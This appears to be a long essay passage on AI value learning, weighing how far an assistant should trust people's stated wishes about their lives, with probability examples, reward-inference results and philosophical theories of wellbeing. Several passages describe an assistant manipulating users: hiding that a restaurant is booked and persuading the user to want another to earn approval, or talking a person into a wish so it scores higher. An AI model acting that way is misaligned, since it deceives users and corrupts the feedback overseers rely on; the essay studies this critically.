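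Real answers probably mix slips with misconceptions. Suppose one person in ten has a misconception that makes every answer wrong, and everyone else answers each question correctly eight times in nine. A single answer is then right four times in five, which is odds of 4 to 1. A second matching answer raises the odds to 6.4 to 1, but further matching answers lower them, to about 2.8 to 1 by the tenth. Someone who slips one time in nine would probably have slipped by then, whereas someone with a misconception gives the same wrong answer every time.

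The shared mistake may come from the assistant itself. Dragan's (2024) talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* gives the example of an assistant that finds a restaurant fully booked. Instead of admitting this, it persuades the user that they would rather eat somewhere else, and the user gives it a thumbs up. An assistant could plant a wish about someone's life in the same way, and asking the person to repeat it would only make the system more confident in it. Dai's two-stage proposal offers some protection, because the system learns the person's wish before it has done anything to influence them.

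### When small errors in the model become large errors in the values

A system can be wrong about people in many ways besides its choice of β. The standard models of behaviour are known to be wrong in most applications, so in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) ask which kinds of error each model can tolerate, and therefore how much error researchers need to remove.

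For a system that learns from one kind of evidence, doubling the assumed β is harmless because it halves the inferred rewards but leaves the options in the right order. A wrong assumption about patience can reverse the order. If an impatient person values music at 10 and the phone at 4, but picks up the phone because the music takes two hours of practice, a system that assumes perfect patience will infer that the music is worth less than 4.

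Skalse and Abate also cite work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) on systems that are wrong about which options a person was choosing among. If the system trusts wishes completely, this error makes even a true wish dangerous. Someone who says "music" with only other hobbies in mind has not ranked it above seeing their children. If the system treats seeing their children as one of the options, it will reject every reward function that ranks that above music, including the true one.

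Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that a model of a person can be almost exactly right and still lead to a badly wrong reward function. They measured the model's error by its KL divergence from the person's behaviour, which is zero when the model gives every action its true probability and rises as its probabilities differ more from the true ones. Their theorem covers any environment with continuous actions, such as steering, and any limit on the divergence, however small. There is always some possible person for whom the model's divergence stays within that limit in every situation, but whose inferred reward parameters are wrong by more than half the largest possible squared distance.

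The proof constructs a person who departs from the model only in the exact actions that the system happens to observe. Hong and colleagues think such a person is unlikely in practice, and that seems right for someone steering a spacecraft in a video game. It is less clear for stated wishes, because a system that trusts only wishes relies on a few answers to predictable questions, and politeness or vanity may distort exactly those answers.

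A similar effect can arise in ordinary life. Suppose someone practises scales every day for 99 days so that they can play at their sister's wedding on the hundredth. One model is that they love scales, and another is that they hate scales but want to play at the wedding. Both models make the same predictions for the first 99 days, so a system that selects models by how well they predict has little basis for choosing the right one. If it settles on the wrong one, it will give the person more scales to practise after the wedding. A stated wish is most useful in a case like this, because "I want to play at my sister's wedding" would identify the right model on the first day.

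Hong and colleagues also found a condition under which the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most (2/*c*)·D, where D is the KL divergence averaged over the situations the person actually meets. The constant *c* depends on how sharply the person's behaviour changes with their reward function. Halving D halves the limit on the error, so better models lower that limit.

The condition is strong log-concavity, which roughly means that if an action becomes less likely as some reward rises, it can't become more likely again as the reward rises further. Stated wishes might not always meet this condition. Someone indifferent to music may say they want none of it in their life, and someone who likes it may ask for more. Someone who loved it so much that a failed career broke their heart may also say they want none of it.

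There is a more direct problem for the stated-wish model. Suppose people's wishes are right 80% of the time and the system assumes they are right with probability *q*. The divergence is then 0.8·ln(0.8/*q*) + 0.2·ln(0.2/(1 − *q*)), which gives these values for options 1 unit apart:

| Assumed reliability of wishes | β | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.19 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.04 |
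| 99.3% | 5 | 0.51 |
| 99.99% | 9.21 | 1.34 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite |

Full trust gives zero probability to a wrong wish, which happens one time in five, so the divergence is infinite and the theorem sets no limit on the error. Even assuming that wishes are right half the time gives a smaller divergence than assuming they are right 99.3% of the time, but a system that did so would learn nothing from wishes, and *c* would be zero.

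Long time spans also weaken the guarantee. For a person who is less patient than the model assumes, Hong and colleagues limit D to 2·|A|·R_max·|γ − γ\*| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ\*)), where |A| is the number of possible actions, R_max is the largest reward, and γ and γ\* are the assumed and real discount factors. A discount factor is the share of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, an assumed factor of 0.99 and a real one of 0.9, the limit is 720, which is far too high to be useful. An assistant planning a person's life would need a discount factor close to 1, where the limit is highest.

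Their experimental results were more encouraging than the worst case. When they simulated people who overestimated their control over events or were too impatient, the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the error in the model. They then asked ten real people to land a spacecraft in the game Lunar Lander. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before reaching the landing pad. As the researchers blended more of this behaviour into the system's model, its estimate of where the players wanted to land improved steadily. In each of these experiments, however, the system had to infer only one number, such as the position of the landing pad.

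A small error in the reward function can still lead to a bad outcome. Hong and colleagues measured the distance between reward functions rather than how well people would fare under them, because some environments magnify small differences. They could not derive any limit on the loss without knowing the environment in advance. Shah's reply depends on the assumption that a utility function close to the true one leads to a future close to the best one.

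### Measuring how reliable wishes are

A designer who doesn't want to trust wishes completely needs a realistic β for them. In simulation, Ghosal and colleagues estimated β with an average error of about 0.05 from 20 pieces of feedback, five for each of four known reward functions. This method won't work for a whole life, because its reward function isn't known, but they also mention that a system could estimate β by averaging over possible reward functions. To do this for wishes, the system would need other evidence to compare them with.

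In the Future of Life Institute interview *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah*, Shah described the appeal of having an AI system work out what people care about from both what they say and what they do. He had become less optimistic about this, partly because of his own research on systematic biases. Still, behaviour reveals things that people never think to mention. Dragan recalls a problem that Shah worked on in her laboratory, in which a robot sent to clean a room finds a carefully built house of cards. Nobody has told the robot to leave it alone, but its presence suggests that somebody cares about it.

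A system that assumes speech and action mostly agree can check how often they do, but its designer can't use that rate to decide which to believe when they conflict. Suppose wishes favour the better of two options with probability *p*, behaviour does so with probability *q*, and their errors are independent. They will agree with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). If they agree 62% of the time, wishes could be right 80% of the time and behaviour 70%, or the other way round.

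Evidence about what people enjoy would also help. Neuroscientists such as Kent Berridge distinguish liking something (getting pleasure from it) from wanting it (feeling driven to seek it out). People can also approve of something, meaning it fits their goals and their idea of who they are, without liking or wanting it. A system could estimate liking from facial expressions or questionnaires, wanting from behaviour, and approving from what people say. In these terms, the person with the phone approves of music and wants to scroll, and the system has to find out which they like.

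Suppose wishes and behaviour agree 62% of the time, signs of liking agree with wishes 74% of the time, and signs of liking agree with behaviour 66% of the time. Let *x* be twice the probability that wishes are right, minus 1, and define *y* for behaviour and *z* for liking in the same way. If all the errors are independent, the product of any two of these numbers is twice the rate at which those two sources agree, minus 1. So *xy* is 0.24, *xz* is 0.48 and *yz* is 0.32. Then *x*² = 0.24 × 0.48 / 0.32 = 0.36, so *x* is either 0.6 or −0.6.

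If *x* is 0.6, wishes are right 80% of the time, behaviour 70% and signs of liking 90%. If *x* is −0.6, all three are worse than chance, as they would be for someone who hates everything they seem to love. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof includes this reversed person, whom a designer can exclude only by assumption.

With the sensible figures, the system can use signs of enjoyment to settle a conflict between a wish and behaviour. Suppose a person wishes for music but spends their evenings on the phone. If they seem to enjoy music more, the odds that music is better are 4 × 3/7 × 9, or about 15 to 1. If they seem to enjoy the phone more, the odds are about 5 to 1 in favour of the phone. The fully trusting system would choose music in both cases.

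The scheme makes a strong assumption that the errors are independent. Ambitious parents can get a child to say they want to play the violin, practise it every day and smile while doing so. The scheme also treats liking as evidence of what is better for a person, which is another normative assumption. Suppose someone says they want to nurse their dying father, and does so, but doesn't enjoy it. With these figures, the system would put the probability that nursing him was the better choice at close to 50%. Most people would find that absurd, and simply believing the wish does better in this case.

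### Acting on a wish less forcefully

A designer can also limit the damage from a wrong wish by having the system make smaller changes. Suppose the true value of *h* hours of music a day is 4*h* − *h*², which is highest at two hours. Starting from a day with one hour of music, a system might correctly work out that the value is 3 and rising by 2 per hour, then assume it keeps rising at that rate, which gives 2*h* + 1. If the system can add only a quarter of an hour, it raises the true value to about 3.4, but if it controls the whole day and fills eight hours with music, it predicts a value of 17 and produces one of −32.

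In October 2024, Dragan gave a similar explanation of why slightly wrong goals had not yet done much harm. She said AI systems had little power to affect the world and were not yet good at pursuing such goals in new situations. She recommended that systems stay uncertain about the reward function. This would help with the eight hours of music, because evidence about one hour should leave a system unsure about eight. She added that uncertainty would not fix systematically biased feedback.

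Full trust also removes any reason to try a wish out first. Suppose a wish for a musical life has an 80% chance of being right. The musical life would be 10 points better than the person's present one if the wish is right, and 30 points worse if it is wrong. Making the change at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. A month's trial might lose half a point to delay if the wish is right, and 1 point to wasted effort if it is wrong, after which the person returns to their old life. The trial's expected value is 0.8 × 9.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 7.4. A system that trusts the wish completely skips the trial, because it compares only 10 points with 9.5.

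If a wrong change leaves the person less than 3 points worse off, skipping the trial is the better choice anyway, so full trust does little harm when mistakes are easy to undo. When mistakes are hard to undo, someone has to judge how the trial went, usually the person who made the wish. The system has to be able to accept their answer if they say they were wrong about music.

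## The objection that the wish itself is second best

Wei Dai doubted his own wishes without trying any of them out. When Shah described the stated-wish model to him in 2018, Dai replied that he was almost certainly "mistaken (or suboptimal)" about how he wanted his life to go. His example was his wish to be free from manipulation. He said he wanted this only because he didn't know how to let an AI argue with him about his values safely and with good results. If he knew how, he might well let it, and avoid the trouble and risk of working out his values on his own. Shah conceded the point, though he thought a system using the model might still come close enough.

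Shah may have conceded too much, because "mistaken" and "suboptimal" describe different failures and Dai's example fits only the milder one.

### Mistaken wishes and second-best wishes

A wish is mistaken if the person already knows enough to see that something else would suit them better. The person with the phone would have a mistaken wish if they had given six concerts, hated them all, and still said they wanted to perform in public. A wish is second best if it is right given what the person knows, but would change if they knew more or had safer help. A traveller who can't read the menu and orders the one dish they recognise has a second-best wish. They weren't wrong to order it, though they might have preferred the fish.

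Suppose the person with the phone is unsure how much music should matter to them, and an AI offers to talk it through. They think there is an even chance that the AI is sound, meaning that its arguments lead people to what is good for them. If they work it out alone, their life will be worth 40. Letting the AI persuade them will make their life worth 100 if the AI is sound and −200 if it isn't.

Letting the AI persuade them then has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 200 = −50, which is 90 less than refusing, so their wish for autonomy is correct. Refusing leaves them 60 worse off if the AI is sound and 240 better off if it isn't. They should accept the offer only if the chance that the AI is sound is above 80%, the point at which both choices are worth 40.

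The same wish would be a mistake for someone with better evidence. If they had good reason to put the chance at 90%, accepting would have an expected value of 70, and refusing out of habit would leave them 30 worse off by their own estimate.

A system that trusts the wish completely can interpret it in two ways. It might conclude that autonomy is better for this person than persuasion by any AI, and keep withholding its arguments even after everyone had established that the system was sound. Or it might treat the wish as a choice made under uncertainty, and conclude only that autonomy looked better than persuasion given what the person then believed. Dai's example refutes the stated-wish model only under the first interpretation.

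The system learns less from the wish under the second interpretation, however. The wish fits someone who thinks the AI has an even chance of being sound and values sound help at 100. It also fits someone who is certain the AI is sound but thinks its help would leave them with a life worth only 30. To tell these people apart, the system needs information on what they believe about it, or has to ask whether they would still refuse if they knew it was sound.

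Dai had more or less answered that question when he said he might well let the AI argue with him. His answer also describes how he wants his life to go, so a system that took him at his word would already have the correction. Other people would answer differently. Someone who wants to reach their own view of music, even if a perfect teacher could teach them a better one, isn't settling for second best. Shah's original example, in which people would have been better off letting the AI make its case, may not apply to such a person.

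### Who could judge that an AI is sound

Dai's answer applies only once somebody has established that the AI is sound. The AI's own claim to be sound is no evidence that it is, because an unsound system would make the same claim.

A useful test has to be one that unsound systems often fail. Suppose every sound AI passes, and the person accepts arguments only from an AI that has passed and otherwise keeps their autonomy. With even odds at the start, the value of relying on the test depends on how many unsound systems get through:

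| Unsound AIs that pass | Chance that an AI that passes is sound | Expected value of relying on the test |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | −50 |
| 50% | 67% | 10 |
| 25% | 80% | 40 |
| 10% | 91% | 58 |
| 0% | 100% | 70 |

The test has to catch more than three-quarters of unsound systems to be better than refusing. Even a perfect test adds only 30 to the expected value, because half the time it confirms that the person was right to refuse.

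How the person feels after the conversation can't serve as the test, because skilful manipulation could leave them convinced and grateful, just as good arguments could. They can't easily judge beforehand either, since they were considering the AI's help because they didn't know the answer. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* suggests that philosophy, and ethics in particular, may be even harder to evaluate than other conceptual research. A podcast episode from the research organisation Forethought discusses whether people could recognise an AI that was better than any human at philosophy, given how hard it is to assess work beyond one's own competence. Nobody has a procedure for checking the claim that this person's family should matter more to them than music in the way a mathematician can check a long proof line by line.

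Philosophical skill might also create a problem. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* considers the possibility that an agent's real values are the ones it would hold after full reflection. If so, an AI would also have such values, and it couldn't be sure they matched any human's. It could therefore be excellent at arguing about values and still be a poor judge of what this person should hear.

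Perhaps the AI only needs to learn not to manipulate people or interfere with their thinking. Dai considered this in a comment under *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, and pointed out that it wouldn't be enough in a world of many AIs serving different owners. Each AI would also have to protect its owner from the others, and would need to tell manipulation from good-faith discussion so that its owner could safely talk to anyone. Dai thought an AI that could do this would be only a small step from one that could actively help, so the task didn't seem much easier than learning to help. He still thought it worth considering separately in case it was.

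He may have been too pessimistic about the ordinary cases. A judge needs no view on the value of music to catch an AI that invents facts, hides a commercial interest or waits until someone is lonely and exhausted before raising the subject. Such checks might stop most clumsy manipulators, but they would do little against an AI that avoided those vulnerable moments and told only the truth, while carefully choosing which facts to mention.

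### What the chosen lives have to show

Dai's two-stage proposal relies on both the wish and people's behaviour in the lives they choose. If the wish has an 80% chance of being right, and behaviour in the chosen life has a 70% chance of revealing the person's values, there is only a 56% chance that both hold, assuming the two are independent.

A person's wish and their behaviour probably aren't independent, since the wish determines the conditions under which they behave. Suppose someone asks for a year of reflection with no AI involved. They may spend most of it on a confusion that a sound AI could have cleared up in a week. Because their wish was second best, the system would then learn their values from the behaviour of someone who never heard the best argument.

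The dependence can also work in the person's favour. During the year, they might find a reliable way to test the AI and decide to accept its help. The second stage would then learn from someone who had that help, although their original wish had excluded it. How much worse off the wish leaves them depends on whether the life they asked for allows them to revise the wish.

The second stage also needs its own mistake model. If the person spends half of the year they asked for scrolling, the system has to decide whether this shows what they value. If it takes all their behaviour at face value, it faces Christiano's problem again, even though the person's circumstances are better. If it goes only by what they say, it relies on a new set of stated wishes, which may also be second best.

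### Wishes that people expect to outgrow

Dai also suggested that we stop treating a present wish as a report of final values. In the same discussion under *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, he asked whether an AI could understand that it was learning "interim" values, which people hold while they try to find out what their real values are. The AI should then not become too attached to those values. He thought it might be possible to stretch the model of a utility function plus mistakes to cover this, but hoped for something more natural.

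Shah replied that uncertainty over utility functions, combined with a prior belief that people make systematic mistakes, might be enough. He agreed that the problem seemed hard and that nobody had yet tackled it in the literature.

His suggestion works in simple cases. Suppose the person with the phone has a spare room, and is equally likely to end up caring about music or about raising plants. If the system turns the room into a music studio today, the result will be worth 10 if they settle on music and 0 if they settle on plants, for an expected value of 5. If it leaves the room empty for a year and then fits it out for whichever they chose, the value is 9, because waiting loses 1. A system that maximises expected utility will wait, without being told that the wish for music is interim. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* similarly argues, on a larger scale, that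 a competent person should now be highly uncertain about morality and should therefore try to keep options open.

But the system waits only because it expects to learn something. Shah points out in a post that an AI that had taken account of all possible information would average over whatever utility functions remained and maximise the result. From then on it would treat the person's values as final, even if the person was still making up their mind.

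If the system counts whatever the person eventually says as their real value, it can get the full 10 instead of 9 by talking them into wanting the studio this afternoon. A designer can prevent this by having the system treat any answer it produced by manipulation as uninformative. The system then has to tell manipulation from honest discussion, an ability that Dai thought would be nearly as hard to build as the ability to help.

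### When the order of arguments decides the outcome

A wish is second best only compared with the wish the person would have with better knowledge, and better knowledge may not produce a single wish. Suppose a person's attachment to a life in music is a number between 0 and 1. It starts at 0.5, and they will choose music if it ends above 0.5. One argument, about not wasting a talent, moves the number halfway from its current value to 1. Another, about the years their parents have left, moves it halfway to 0.

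The order in which they hear the same two arguments changes their choice. If they hear about talent first, they go from 0.5 to 0.75 and then down to 0.375, so they stay near their parents. If they hear about their parents first, they go from 0.5 down to 0.25 and then up to 0.625, so they choose music.

The order of the arguments wouldn't affect an ideal Bayesian reasoner. If one argument multiplies the odds for music by 3 and the other halves them, even odds become 1.5 to 1 in either order. A commenter in the 2018 thread made the related point that people who reasoned correctly from shared origins should converge despite their different experiences. Someone replied that this assumes human values are a fact about the world that people can have beliefs about, which is at least controversial. Someone deciding how much music should matter may be partly choosing a value rather than discovering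 one, and the rules of probability don't determine that choice.

This makes "sound" harder to define. An AI could give the person only true premises and valid reasoning, and still decide the outcome by choosing which argument comes last. In the autonomy example, a single value of 100 stood for the life that sound arguments lead to. If the order of the arguments changes which life that is, there may be several values, and the person's refusal may be second best compared with only some of them.

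*The (un)reliability of moral judgments* reviews research on whether irrelevant factors sway moral judgement, including the order in which people meet moral dilemmas and the disgust they happen to feel at the time. It finds some evidence of such effects, but the evidence is not strong because the methods have weaknesses. A person's answer to a dilemma in a laboratory is also very different from a goal they have lived with for ten years.

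Lukas, the commenter who identified strongly with his reflective goals, thought it obvious that he would have turned out differently if he had discovered the philosopher Peter Singer and the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky in another order. But he hoped that order would matter less from now on. As long as nobody put pressure on him that wasn't designed to help, he expected that the order of new arguments alone would very rarely decide whether he kept or dropped something he considered very important. He admitted it was tricky to decide how far to protect his present goals at the expense of philosophical progress.

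With the unlimited simulation that Shah had allowed, a system could check whether Lukas was right about himself. It could run a hundred lives in which he hears the same arguments in different orders. If he still cares about honesty towards his friends in 98 of them, the system can safely rely on that. If he prefers a career in music in 55, his present values don't settle the matter, and the system could leave the choice to him. No one can run this test on a living person, who can't unhear the first argument.

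### Checking statements with more statements

If people's wishes may be wrong, a designer might have people label which statements are unreliable. Armstrong objected in *Normative assumptions* that this is "just asking humans again, at a meta level". Someone who can mislead others, or themselves, by saying "I am not racist" can do it again by adding that the last statement was true. Having one group label another group's statements only uses the first group's biases to assess the second's.

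Dai's objection has the same difficulty. His claim that he is almost certainly mistaken about how he wants his life to go is a belief about his wishes, and the stated-wish model doesn't exempt such beliefs from error. On the strict reading, the system ignores his claim. If the designer extends the exemption to cover it, the system has to accept both his wish and his claim that the wish is wrong, and no utility function can satisfy both.

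Checking a person's stated wish still helps, despite the regress. Their sister may know that they have talked about music for years and never opened the piano. She is fallible too, but her errors are different from theirs, so her opinion is useful evidence. It is less useful if she has always wanted a musician in the family. At some point, though, the designer has to accept somebody's judgement without a further check.

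Armstrong accepted this too, and hoped only to start from better human answers. His later research agenda puts the stopping point at the highest level of preference. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* describes a system that sorts a person's preferences by level, combines those at the highest level first, and revises its procedure before moving to the next. It would apply a preference about preferences, such as "ignore what I say I want when I've just had a row with my family", before the wish for music. Many people would want their advisers to treat them this way. The risk is that a mistake at the highest level affects everything below it, and most people have thought much less about how others should interpret their wishes than about the wishes themselves.

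Replacing the human judges with AIs doesn't remove the regress either. In the Forethought episode about recognising philosophical skill, the interviewer Fin Moorhouse doubted that recursive self-evaluation would work well enough. An AI with a subtly wrong idea of good reasoning may approve of its own reasoning at every level.

### Wishes that leave room for correction

The best reply to Dai is that, under his own proposal, people's wishes have to be right about less than his objection assumes. In its first stage, people choose only the conditions for finding out what is good for them, so someone can be quite wrong about music and still be right to want a year to think about it.

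A second-best wish of this kind may also do little harm. Suppose the AI in the autonomy example is sound, and the loss of 60 is spread evenly over fifty years. If the person finds a reliable test after five years and changes their mind, they will have lost only 6. Accepting help from an unsound AI is harder to undo, since someone who has fallen for its arguments may see no reason to go back. This is a good reason for a system to respect a wish for autonomy even when the wish seems second best.

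For this to work, the system has to let later wishes replace earlier ones, which it can do without deciding that anyone was mistaken. Someone who has 50% confidence in the AI is right to refuse its arguments, and is also right to accept them five years later when their confidence has risen to 95%.

Always following the person's latest wish would be dangerous, though. An AI could ignore the person's refusal, win them over, and then point to their sincere request to continue. A safer rule is to count a later wish only if the person reached it under conditions their earlier wish allowed. The two-stage proposal has roughly this structure, because the system learns only from lives that fit what the person first asked for.

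The rule depends on a first wish that allows for later correction. Dai imagined people asking for help with thinking, but someone might ask the AI to make sure they never lose their faith and never hear a good argument against it. A system that follows this wish prevents the reflection that might have changed it. If the designer overrules the wish, the designer is no longer trusting what people say about how they want their lives to go.

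Even people who ask to reflect may not know how to do it well. In a comment about society's long-run future, Dai wrote that such problems seem to need a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, the study of how to do philosophy. The breakthrough would have to show the right way to deliberate about values and convince everyone of it. He also thought that morality was largely a status game, which people are reluctant to admit because admitting it lowers their own status. The person with the phone may come to say they love music during their year among friends who play, because those friends admire musicians.

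Dai's demand for a method that convinces everyone is stricter than one person's life requires. Two neighbours can reflect in different ways and reach different answers without either being harmed. In Forethought's interview *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Dai and Fin Moorhouse discuss whether a good future needs philosophical agreement or whether well-designed institutions would be enough. For a single life, the institution might be as simple as a rule that the AI asks again every year and makes no irreversible changes in between.

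### Whether there is a best way to judge mistakes

Calling a wish second best implies that something else would be better. In the autonomy example, we could tell which option was better from the numbers 100, 40 and −200, but nobody can look up such numbers for a real life.

This is what troubled the commenter in the 2018 thread who found Shah's use of "best" obscure. The commenter imagined ranking whole courses of action, making many difficult judgement calls and feeling nervous throughout about making some kind of mistake. They took Shah's wording to mean that there was a "best" mistake model, independent of people's own judgement, and that by learning more about it people could become steadily more confident that they were no longer going wrong. The commenter thought people would always be nervous, because they couldn't properly describe the standard they were measuring themselves against.

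They didn't want to give up the idea altogether. The discovery of cognitive biases had shown people errors they hadn't known they were making, and another discovery might do the same. A word like "best" could serve as a placeholder for whatever people came to understand later.

Shah agreed that the calls would be difficult and said only that there is, in principle, a best way to make them. He accepted that he was assuming a best mistake model, but he wouldn't say that it had to be independent of people's own judgement.

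That answer avoids a standard that nobody could recognise, but it leaves open whose judgement counts, and when. Before talking to the AI, the person with the phone may think a life in music is best, and afterwards think it would have been a waste. If their own judgement helps determine what is best, the conversation may have corrected a mistake or changed what would count as one.

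## Philosophical accounts of wishes about a whole life

Whether the wish for a life in music is a mistake depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it, which philosophers disagree about. Parfit (1984) sorted their answers into three kinds in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*. Hedonistic theories favour the happiest life. Desire-fulfilment theories favour the life that best satisfies the person's desires. Objective list theories hold that certain things, such as knowledge or being a good parent, are good for people whether or not they want them.

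The stated-wish model is closest to a desire theory that Parfit called the Success Theory, which counts only people's desires about their own lives. Suppose you meet a stranger who seems to be dying, strongly hope that they recover, and never hear of them again. If they do recover, you have got what you wanted, but it would be strange to say that your life has gone better. A desire about your own life counts even if you never learn whether it was fulfilled. Parfit imagined a parent in exile who wanted very much to be a successful parent, but whose children fail because of the way he brought them up. On this theory his life has gone worse even though the news never reaches him, and an assistant that judged his life by his mood would miss this.

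### Daily cravings and a preference about the whole

People have thousands of desires about their own lives, and a theory has to combine them. A summative theory gives each satisfied desire a positive number and each frustrated one a negative number, based on the desire's strength, and adds them up. A global theory counts only global preferences, which are about a whole life or a part of it considered as a whole. Parfit thought the global version was more plausible and used addiction as his main example.

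Parfit imagines that someone who knows you hold a summative theory offers to improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. You will then wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The injections are neither pleasant nor painful, the desire hurts only if you leave it unsatisfied for an hour, and you will always have ample supplies. The rest of your day stays the same. Parfit supposes that you would rather not become an addict and would always regret becoming one. But the regret would be mild, since the addiction causes you little trouble beyond carrying the drug around.

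Suppose satisfying the morning desire counts for 10 points a day, and the frustrated wish to be free of the drug counts for −3. The addiction then adds 7 points a day, or 102,200 over forty years, so under the summative theory you should accept it. This seems absurd, because you gain nothing from having a desire created and then satisfied. Under the global theory, only your preference against being an addict counts. You hold that preference both before and after the first injection, so you should refuse.

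Parfit considered saving the summative theory by ignoring any desire that a person would prefer not to have. This would exclude the craving, but also the desire to be out of pain, which people in pain would prefer not to have either. The revised theory would imply that great pain isn't bad for them.

Parfit's other example compares fifty superb years with an endless life that is barely worth living. If each superb year is worth 100 points and each dull one is worth 1, the dull life has the higher total after 5,000 years. Parfit didn't believe the dull life would ever be the better one, and thought he would probably prefer the fifty years whichever life he had.

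These examples make the best case for letting a wish for music outweigh any number of evenings on the phone, but they are unusually clear-cut. Unlike the drug, which gives no pleasure, scrolling may be restful or funny. Someone who gives up music may also stop missing it, whereas the addict keeps the same global preference throughout.

Parfit's argument also has a condition that a stated wish may not meet. He says that a global theory can ignore the morning cravings because you already considered them when forming your preference about the whole. Someone who wishes for music on a Sunday morning may not have considered how tired they are on Tuesday nights. If they haven't, a system that ignores those evenings isn't following Parfit's reasoning.

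### What a better-informed self would want

Parfit's theory also depends on more than the person's present wish. He imagines choosing to stay at home and read *King Lear* instead of going to a party, and never regretting it. This lack of regret can't show that reading was better for him, because he would never have regretted going to the party either, and each evening would then be better than the other. Parfit therefore counts the preferences he would have had under each alternative, and their strength. If he would have been mildly glad of the party but is very glad of *King Lear*, then reading was better for him.

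On this view, the wish for music is mistaken if some other life would satisfy stronger global preferences, including those the person would have while living it. They might be pleased with a life in music but, if they became a gardener, prefer the gardener's life far more strongly. A system that trusts only the present wish ignores the preferences the person would have in other lives.

Full-information theories go further. Parfit quotes the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick's suggestion that a person's good is what they would now want if they had "accurately foreseen and adequately realised in imagination" the consequences of every course open to them. In the 1980s, Peter Railton proposed asking what this informed self would want the actual person to want. The change matters because the informed self and the actual person need different things. Someone who already knew everything about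 the piano would have no use for lessons, but might still want their uninformed self to take them.

For Railton, a wish is mistaken if the informed adviser would advise against it, even if it is sincere and carefully considered. The actual wish is only evidence of what the adviser would say. Wei Dai's worry that his wish for autonomy was second best fits this view. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes how an AI system might aim at informed preferences by modelling what people would want if they knew more or thought harder. The designer then has to trust the model's account of a person who doesn't exist, and the actual person can't easily contradict it.

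In the 1990s, David Sobel and Connie Rosati doubted that a single informed self could compare all the lives a person might lead. Some lives are hard to understand without living them, and living one affects how the next one seems. A person who remembered ten years of touring the world might find village life dull, although someone who had never left the village would love it. An informed self who forgot each life before trying the next couldn't compare them, while one who remembered them all may have become so unlike the actual person that it is unclear why their advice should count.

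This problem is serious for comparing every possible life, but less serious for the decisions people usually face. Someone deciding whether to spend two evenings a week on music doesn't need an adviser who has also lived as a monk and a soldier. Parfit's method avoids the need for a single adviser by comparing how strongly the person would prefer each life while living it. But that comparison requires a common scale for the preferences of people with different characters, which nobody has.

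Sidgwick eventually rejected his own suggestion for another reason, which was that even with full information, people might want something worthless. John Rawls imagined a man who prefers to spend his life counting blades of grass, and Parfit added that the man knows he could do important work in applied mathematics instead. On a desire theory, counting grass could be best for him. Sidgwick concluded that what is good for a person is what they would want if their desires were "in harmony with reason", which adds a standard besides the person's own desires.

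An objective list theorist has such a standard and can say that the grass-counter's wish is mistaken because counting grass has little value. Under the Success Theory, deception is bad for people because they don't want it, whereas an objective list theorist holds that they don't want it because it is bad for them. If a designer adopts the objective list explanation, someone has to write the list, which brings back the hand-written goals that value learning was meant to avoid.

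Parfit thought it was a poor defence of a desire theory to say that real people never have such bizarre preferences, because anyone who accepts that the theory fails in imagined cases has already abandoned it. The rarity of these preferences is more reassuring to someone designing an assistant, because a design rule doesn't have to define what is good in every possible case, and it would be a great success if it failed only people who want to spend their lives counting blades of grass.

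### Experiences that change the person who judges them

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) argues that people can't judge some lives in advance. Her best-known example is having a first child. You can't know what it will be like for you until you have done it, and doing it may change what you care about. You therefore lack the information you need to choose by imagining what each life will be like and picking the better one. On her account, a wish based on such imagining is unfounded, though it may turn out well. The system can't check the wish against the person's later verdict without deciding whether the earlier or later self has more right to judge.

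Suppose someone rates life without children 6 points better than life as a parent, but after having a child would rate life as a parent 9 points better. A system that takes a weighted average of the two verdicts would recommend having no children only if it gave the present self more than 60% of the weight. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out that it is difficult to decide how to weight past, present and future selves, and that treating them as separate voters ignores the practical unity that makes them one person. Ronald Dworkin and Rebecca Dresser disagreed about a medical version of this problem, in which a person with dementia seems content with a life they had earlier said they didn't want.

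Paul suggests choosing according to whether you want to discover what the new life is like and who you will become. That wish doesn't depend on predicting whether you will enjoy that life. People can also ask parents who were once much like them, though this helps less if parents differ widely in how they react to parenthood.

Her argument is also weaker against wishes that aren't about how life feels. Parfit's exile wants to be a good parent, and he can want this without knowing what success would feel like. The person with the phone might want to play at their grandmother's funeral because she taught them, whether or not they enjoy performing. Paul's argument gives an assistant a reason to ask whether someone wants music for the experience or for something else, and to rely less on the wish if it rests on an experience they have never had.

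### Wishes that have shrunk to fit

Someone who grew up in a family that could not afford instruments may say that a radio is all the music they want. They have thought about it, they listen every evening and they are content. Philosophers call such a wish an adaptive preference if the person came to want less because little was available.

Behaviour and signs of enjoyment probably won't show that such a wish has adapted, because they have probably adapted too. Parfit's comparison may also favour the radio, since a person who expects little can be very glad of what they have, while someone who has trained for years may be ambivalent about being a good musician. Full information might help, but only if the informed self isn't still adjusting its hopes to the same surroundings.

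Jon Elster argued in *Sour Grapes* (1983) that the problem lies in how the preference arises. The fox in the fable can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Elster objected to this kind of unnoticed adjustment, but not to a deliberate effort to want only what one can have. On his account, the wish for a radio is suspect if the person came to it, without noticing, because they lacked an instrument.

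Martha Nussbaum wrote about women brought up to expect very little, and she judges preferences formed in this way by their content. She thinks a society should secure a list of central capabilities, such as bodily health and the ability to take part in political life, even for people who have learned not to ask for them. In 2011, Serene Khader combined this attention to content with attention to how preferences form. She was concerned with preferences that are inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, that arose in conditions unfavourable to it, and that the person would probably give up under better conditions.

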